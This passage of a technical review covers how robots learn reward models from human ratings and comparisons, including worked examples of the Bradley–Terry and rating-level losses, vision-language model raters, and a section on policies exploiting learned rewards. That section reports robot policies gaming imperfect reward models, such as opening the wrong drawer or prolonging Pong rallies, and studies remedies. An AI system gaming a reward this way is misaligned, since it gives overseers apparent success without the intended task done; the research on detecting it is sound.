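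The rise from 6.8 to 8 is hard to interpret. Both numbers are estimates from the reward model trained on the ratings, and the person may have become better at taking the bottle over dozens of handovers. To separate the robot's improvement from the person's, the researchers could have brought back the original controller at the end without telling the person. Kupcsik and colleagues do not say whether the raters were authors.

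The mini-golf study is the best evidence here that outsiders can teach a physical robot a location it has not been told. But the task did not require the robot to improve a long motion step by step, and the result does not show how often the robot hit the target that the participant had scored highest.

The students in the 2026 study started with much more already prepared for them. A neural network had learned the features from the sampled motions, and Dennler and colleagues acknowledge relying on a collection of behaviours that already did the task. The students therefore chose among ways of handing over a cup rather than teaching the robot to hand one over. The scores also combine the handovers with a second task, in which a small robot made happy, sad and angry gestures.

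In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the robot also learned from demonstrations. The researchers recorded 1,000 handovers between people, and the robot used these to predict where its hand should go as the receiver moved. They used comparisons only to fine-tune the arm's stiffness and damping, the force at which the gripper opened, and how far ahead in time the robot aimed to compensate for delays in the camera and the arm. People found these handovers quicker and more comfortable than ones at a fixed place. That result is for the whole system, and most of what the robot learned about where and when to hand over an object came from the recordings.

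### Teaching by people who don't know the algorithm

The later studies suggest that non-experts would give numerical ratings when they are sure. Kupcsik and colleagues noticed that people mostly gave absolute ratings to very good or very bad handovers. A method that accepts both ratings and comparisons lets people compare the rest.

People also need something to compare each motion with. In a pilot study, Dennler and colleagues found that participants wanted to refer back to motions they had seen earlier, so the researchers added an on-screen box for saving a favourite. Olsthoorn's annotated graphs had served the same purpose.

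Recruited raters may also lose patience with a robot that asks informative questions. The information-gain method picks motions that its current reward model scores about equally. When that model is a weighted sum of features, these motions tend to be mediocre once the model approaches what the person wants, so the person doesn't see the robot improve. Dennler and colleagues instead draw candidates from around the best motions so far and show three that differ clearly from one another. When participants ranked three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), this one averaged 1.48, compared with 0.63 for information gain. It was not significantly easier to use than information gain, so participants probably preferred it because they could see progress. The robots of Daniel and colleagues and of Olsthoorn mostly ask about their latest attempts, which should also let the rater see progress.

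Safety limits what recruited raters can be shown. In the user study of *Asking Smarter Questions*, participants made ten comparisons for each of two tasks, but they watched simulated motions because running arbitrary motions on a real robot would be unsafe. A safety filter would not have solved this, because the robot would then show only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model trained on that data gives too much reward to behaviour that people would reject. Participants in *CRED* likewise compared pairs of motions, six for each task. Physical robots then used the learned rewards, but they did not produce the motions that people judged. The hand in Darmstadt could fail to grasp a small box without endangering anyone, but an arm that swings past a person's face could injure them.

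Studies using simulated robots and recruited raters suggest that more general reward models need far more answers. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not authors compared videos of a simulated robot pressing a button and opening a door. They gave 500 answers per task, about eighteen times as many as in the longest grasping trial. The tasks and models differ too much to compare directly, but few people would give 500 answers to teach their own robot one movement.

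Recruited raters may also want something different from what the experimenter's formula measures. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers read a description of the task, practised, and then compared short animations. The screen showed each animation's true return to help with close cases. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers still preferred the animation with the lower return, which a programmed expert would have counted as an error, because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

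## Learning the features as well as the reward

Most reward models described so far receive a short list of numbers that a designer chose, such as Olsthoorn's segment means. A neural network can instead take whatever the robot measures at each moment, such as joint positions or camera images, and learn from the judgements which patterns matter. The designer then doesn't have to choose features or divide the motion into segments.

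### Finding the moment from whole-motion grades

The usual design gives the network the state of the robot at one time step, sₜ, and the network outputs a reward for that step, r̂(sₜ). The predicted return of a motion is the sum:

R̂(τ) = Σ r̂(sₜ)

The person grades only whole motions, so the network gets no direct information about which step earned the grade. But the step rewards have to add up to the right grade for every rated motion, and this can show which moment matters.

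Suppose a motion has three moments, the hand is either on the left or on the right at each, and the hidden task is to be on the right at the second moment. The person grades each motion 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let a, b and c be the rewards for being on the right at the first, second and third moments. The reward for being on the left is always 0.

| Motion | Grade | What the rewards must satisfy |
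|---|---|---|
| Right, left, right | 0 | a + c = 0 |
| Right, right, left | 1 | a + b = 1 |
| Left, right, right | 1 | b + c = 1 |

The only solution is a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, so three grades for whole motions are enough to identify both the place and the time. The same principle applies with hundreds of time steps and a continuous range of positions, but the network needs far more grades. As with time segments, the motions also have to vary enough. If the hand were always on the same side at the second and third moments, b and c could not be separated using the grades.

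This works only because the network's input includes the time. If the input were only the position, being on the right would earn the same reward d at every moment. All three motions spend two moments on the right, so each would have a predicted return of 2d, even though their grades differ. A larger network or more grades would not help, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Adding the hand's velocity to the input helps only a little. A hand that loops out to the left and back, then to the right and back, has the same positions and velocities as one that makes the two loops in the opposite order. Discounting later steps makes the order matter, but the weights fall steadily, so they cannot emphasize a moment in the middle. The designer has to supply either the time or enough history for the network to infer it. By supplying the time, the designer hints that timing may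 matter without specifying which moment does.

The policy also needs a clock. If its only input is the hand's current position, it cannot time the hand to arrive after 2.5 seconds, even with a perfect reward model. Olsthoorn's motion controller has a built-in clock, the phase.

### The logistic rule for comparisons

When people compare motions, the standard training rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person chooses motion A over motion B with probability

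P(A over B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B))

This is a logistic function of the difference between the two returns, close in shape to the cumulative normal curve in the Gaussian process version. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice.

Suppose the network predicts returns of −0.4 for A and −1.2 for B. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if she chooses A and 1.17 if she chooses B. If she chooses B, training raises B's predicted return and lowers A's. The adjustment is proportional to the error in the predicted probability, which is 0.69 if she chooses B and 0.31 if she chooses A.

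Because each return is a sum, the same adjustment applies to every step of a motion. Wherever A and B were in the same state at the same time, the increase and the decrease cancel out. A comparison therefore changes the rewards only for steps where the motions differ. This is how the network gradually narrows down the important moment.

### Backflips from 900 comparisons

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this rule to train neural networks on much harder tasks than earlier work on human feedback had attempted. Researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons, but mostly with hand-coded features and few degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues cite both papers by Daniel and colleagues and choose questions in a similar way. They train three networks on different random samples of the answers and ask about the pairs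 of motions on which the networks disagree most.

The main robot experiments used eight simulated tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell. Contractors who did not know the algorithm made the comparisons for six tasks, and an author made them for the other two. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, though each task had only one run with human answers. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as those of an error-free programmed expert to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot, for which human answers worked better. People had been asked to prefer clips in which that robot stood upright, and this guidance helped.

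The authors themselves then taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward formula. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes this as 900 bits of feedback, which is an upper limit.

Christiano and colleagues, like Olsthoorn, took care not to reveal the task. Simulated robot tasks often end an attempt when the robot falls over, which shows that falling is bad. The group replaced these endings with a penalty that the robot had to learn about. In their video-game experiments, they blacked out the score.

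None of the eight tasks depends on a hidden moment. Running fast or staying upright is equally good at any time, so a reward that ignores time is enough. Short clips would also make a via-point hard to rate, because a rater who sees two seconds of motion can't tell whether the clip began one second or five seconds into the attempt. The clip would have to show a clock, with the same time stamp given to the network.

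The group made the rule more tolerant of mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.05, or 0.67. The assumption has little effect on close comparisons, but it limits the loss from a single careless answer to about 3, however low that answer's original probability was.

They also tried training on scores for clips instead of comparisons, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Each score was the clip's true total reward from the simulator, so inconsistent human ratings can't explain the difference. They suggest that the rewards varied too much in size for the network to fit the scores easily.

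### Sorting motions into rating levels

Rating levels avoid part of this difficulty because the network only has to predict whether a motion is, for example, "bad" or "good". White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, first rescale the predicted returns so that the lowest among the rated motions is 0 and the highest is 1. If R̃ is the rescaled return of a motion, and level i lies between the boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, the probability that the person chooses level i is

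Q(i) = exp(−k(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R̃ − Bⱼ)(R̃ − Bⱼ₊₁))

The product of the two differences is negative only if R̃ lies between a level's boundaries, so that level gets the highest probability. A larger k means the person applies the boundaries more strictly. The loss is again the negative log probability of the level the person chose.

Take five equally wide levels, k = 30 and a motion with a rescaled return of 0.55.

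| Level | Range | Probability | Loss if the person chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 0–0.2 | 0.001 | 6.6 |
| Bad | 0.2–0.4 | 0.095 | 2.4 |
| OK | 0.4–0.6 | 0.573 | 0.6 |
| Good | 0.6–0.8 | 0.315 | 1.2 |
| Very good | 0.8–1 | 0.016 | 4.2 |

The algorithm sets the boundaries from the person's own ratings. If she has called six of ten motions bad, three OK and one good, it sorts the motions by predicted return from lowest to highest, then puts one boundary halfway between the sixth and seventh and the other halfway between the ninth and tenth. A strict rater and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries.

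White and colleagues first tested the method with ratings computed from a known reward. They gave 1,000 ratings or comparisons to a simulated two-legged walker and 2,000 to a four-legged robot, with ten runs each. Ratings with five or six levels did better than comparisons for the walker, while ratings with two or three levels did better for the four-legged robot, where more levels made the results worse. In another test, an author rated a running robot using between two and eight levels, and three to seven levels worked better than two or eight.

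Twenty people then each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, using one of three simulated robots. Ratings led to similar or better performance than comparisons on the two tasks with a known reward. Participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating, and gave about 14 ratings per minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons.

This study used only two levels, "bad" and "good", so a rating could convey at most one bit, the same as a comparison. The usual argument for ratings is that they give finer detail, but here their advantage was speed, since people had to watch one clip instead of two. White and colleagues also point out that their method does not try to distinguish between motions with the same rating. This would matter late in learning, when most motions are good, so they suggest switching to comparisons then.

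### Predicting a level and a number together

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, keep the rule for levels and add a second one, which turns each rating into a number and trains the network to predict that number. They argue, incorrectly, that the first rule ignores the order of the levels, treating a 3 as no closer to a 4 than to a 1. In the table above, the loss for a motion the model considers OK rises from 1.2 if the person says "good" to 4.2 if they say "very good".

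The combined loss is

L = L_class / 2λ₁² + log λ₁ + L_number / 2λ₂² + log λ₂

where L_class is the loss for the levels, L_number is the squared error for the numbers, and the network learns λ₁ and λ₂ along with everything else. For a given loss, the best λ² equals that loss. If L_class is 1.2 and L_number is 0.3, the two rules get weights of 0.42 and 1.67, so the one that currently fits better counts for more.

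The group converts level y to a number with log(1 + αΣy), where α = 0.5. As printed, the sum adds the level once per time step, so for a clip of 50 steps, levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The gap between levels 0 and 1 is about five times the gap between levels 1 and 2, which a person who uses the levels evenly would not intend.

Despite the paper's title, no people gave ratings. The group computed 2,000 ratings per setting from a known reward, choosing the boundaries between levels by hand. They tested six simulated tasks with two to six rating levels and ran each setting ten times. The combined rule consistently did better than levels alone, and with a suitable number of levels it beat a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. The comparison with the standard algorithm slightly favors the combined rule, because the group could pick the best of five settings after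 seeing the results. The group says the learned weights are there to cope with human inconsistency, but the computed ratings contained none, so the experiments could not show whether the weights do this.

### How many more judgements a network needs

Networks have needed tens or hundreds of times as many judgements as the Gaussian process methods.

| Study | Reward model | Judgements per task | Who judged |
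|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel and colleagues, grasping | Gaussian process | 6–27 ratings | An author |
| Olsthoorn, human trials | Gaussian process | 25–59 ratings | The author |
| Bıyık and colleagues, mini-golf | Gaussian process | 15 comparisons | Recruited participants |
| Christiano and colleagues, main robot tasks | Network | 700 comparisons | Mostly contractors |
| White and colleagues, user study | Network | About 420 ratings | Recruited participants |
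| Wu and colleagues | Network | 2,000 ratings | A known reward |

The difference in human time is smaller than the difference in the number of judgments. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took 35 to 58 minutes. If someone needs 20 seconds to watch and grade an eight-second motion, the 25 ratings in Olsthoorn's shortest human trial would take about eight minutes.

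Robot time may be the greater obstacle. White et al. and Wu et al. both trained their simulated robots for four million time steps. At 20 steps per second, a physical robot would need about 56 hours, compared with 33 minutes for Olsthoorn's 250 rollouts. Much of the extra time is due to the policy, which was also a large network learning from scratch, rather than to the reward model.

These studies used different tasks, and none tested both kinds of reward model on the same hidden via-point. For an arm with a measured hand position, the Gaussian process is probably the better choice, because a designer can supply useful features without revealing the goal. A network makes more sense when nobody can say what the features should be, as with a backflip.

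### Vision-language models as raters

Human judgements are the expensive part of this method, so researchers have begun to replace the person with a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of text and images. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini receives images of a robot's behaviour and a written description of the task. It writes an analysis, then gives a rating, for example from "very bad" to "very good". A smaller network learns to predict these ratings, using the rule of White and colleagues, and supplies the rewards during training.

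That rule was unstable with these ratings for two reasons. Early in training, almost all ratings are "bad", so a batch may contain only one level. The level boundaries then become meaningless, and the network tends to predict the most common rating for everything. Luu and colleagues therefore include all the levels in every batch. Gemini also gives some wrong ratings. To limit their effect, they replace the logarithmic loss with the mean absolute error, which equals 2(1 − Q) for the chosen level. In the earlier example, a mistaken "very bad" would give a loss of 2.0 instead of 6.6, compared with 0.9 for "OK".

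Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, instead trained a vision-language model specifically to score robot videos from 1 to 5. On 2,831 test videos with labels that people had checked, its scores were off by 0.67 levels on average, the lowest error among 22 models. (The others included GPT-5 at 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 at 0.91, both from 2025.)

They then used the model to improve the behaviour of a physical arm that had already learned from demonstrations. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials.

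| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person had to judge every attempt, which meant at least 86 judgements per task, since training lasted 6,000 time steps and each attempt took at most 70. RoboReward replaced all of these judgements and achieved most of the improvement, although with 20 trials the difference between 80% and 90% could easily be due to chance.

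A vision-language model can judge a motion only against a written goal. The instruction "pick up the brown monkey and move it on top of the yellow towel" names both the object and the destination. For a hidden via-point, the instruction would have to state where the point is and when the hand should cross it, which is the information Olsthoorn withholds. Only the rater needs the text, and the contractors of Christiano and colleagues also worked from written instructions. But a person can grade a motion without being able to put the goal into words, and a vision-language model can't learn what that person wants from an incomplete description.

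Even a complete description might not be enough to learn the timing. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. The model always receives eight frames, however long the video is, because it might otherwise judge motions by their length. In an eight-second motion, the frames are more than a second apart, so a half-second delay at the via-point might not be visible. The same motion at twice the speed would produce the same eight frames.

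Paraphrasing the task can also make vision-language reward models give contradictory rewards to the same motion, according to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026), which presents a benchmark called ROBORMBENCH. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses this sensitivity to adapt a model. Before training the robot, it searches for an instruction with which the model correctly recognises success in a few demonstrations, so it again requires someone who can perform the task. The search could instead look for the wording that best reproduces a person's ratings of a few motions, which would bring it closer to active reward learning.

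### When the policy exploits the reward model

A network that learns its own features may rely on ones that happened to correlate with good ratings in the training data but have little to do with the task. The policy can then get a high learned reward through those features without doing the task well.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simulated arm that had to open the middle one of several drawers. Before further training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The group then trained it with different rewards, using three or five runs for each, and tested every trained policy on 512 attempts. "True completion" is the simulator's record of whether the task was done.

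| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The problem also appeared on a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% over 120 trials with policies trained on Robometer's scores, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on true completion.

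An experimenter could easily miss this, because success rose as well and Robometer seemed accurate. It scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Its scores evidently depended on whether a drawer opened, but not much on which one. When the group changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle one higher.

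This can happen even if the policy doesn't prefer the wrong drawer. In the type of training Luo and colleagues analyse, the best policy multiplies the probability of each motion by exp(r/β), where r is the motion's reward and a smaller β means stronger optimization. Olsthoorn's policy update uses the same kind of exponential weights. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received its group's average score, the proportions would change as follows.

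| 1/β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both increase, replacing attempts that accomplish nothing. This simplified calculation comes close to the measured results of about 27% and 25%.

It also suggests a test to run before training. The robot makes a few hundred attempts, someone labels the failures, and the experimenter checks whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. In all nine of the group's studies, this test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, seven times in advance. For a hidden via-point, the experimenter would check motions that reach the right place at the wrong time.

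The most successful remedy removed the misleading cue. After each simulated attempt, the group put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. An attempt that opened the upper drawer then looked as if it had accomplished nothing. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1 points. In a second task, stacking cubes, the ordinary Robometer reward had raised wrong-cube failures from 20% to 69%, and the corrected reward eliminated them. But the method requires a simulator and a list of the objects that matter, so people must again supply some task knowledge by hand.

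Simpler remedies did not work as well. Weaker optimization only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Giving no reward when any other object moved also failed, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

Better training data can help a model take the instruction into account. Lee and colleagues paired videos of successful attempts with instructions for other tasks, and cut some videos short to show partial progress. Without these examples, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels. But in the drawer task, the larger RoboReward model still gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the robot performing the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

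Another safeguard is to keep collecting human judgements while the policy learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. When people make new comparisons throughout training, they see the behaviour the policy has found and can rate it lower.

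This safeguard depends on asking about the right motions. The robot hand with the broken thumb could use its Gaussian process to flag unfamiliar grasps. Christiano and colleagues instead chose questions by how much their networks disagreed, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Networks trained on the same answers can also make the same mistake about a motion, and a robot that asks only where they disagree would then never show that motion to the person.
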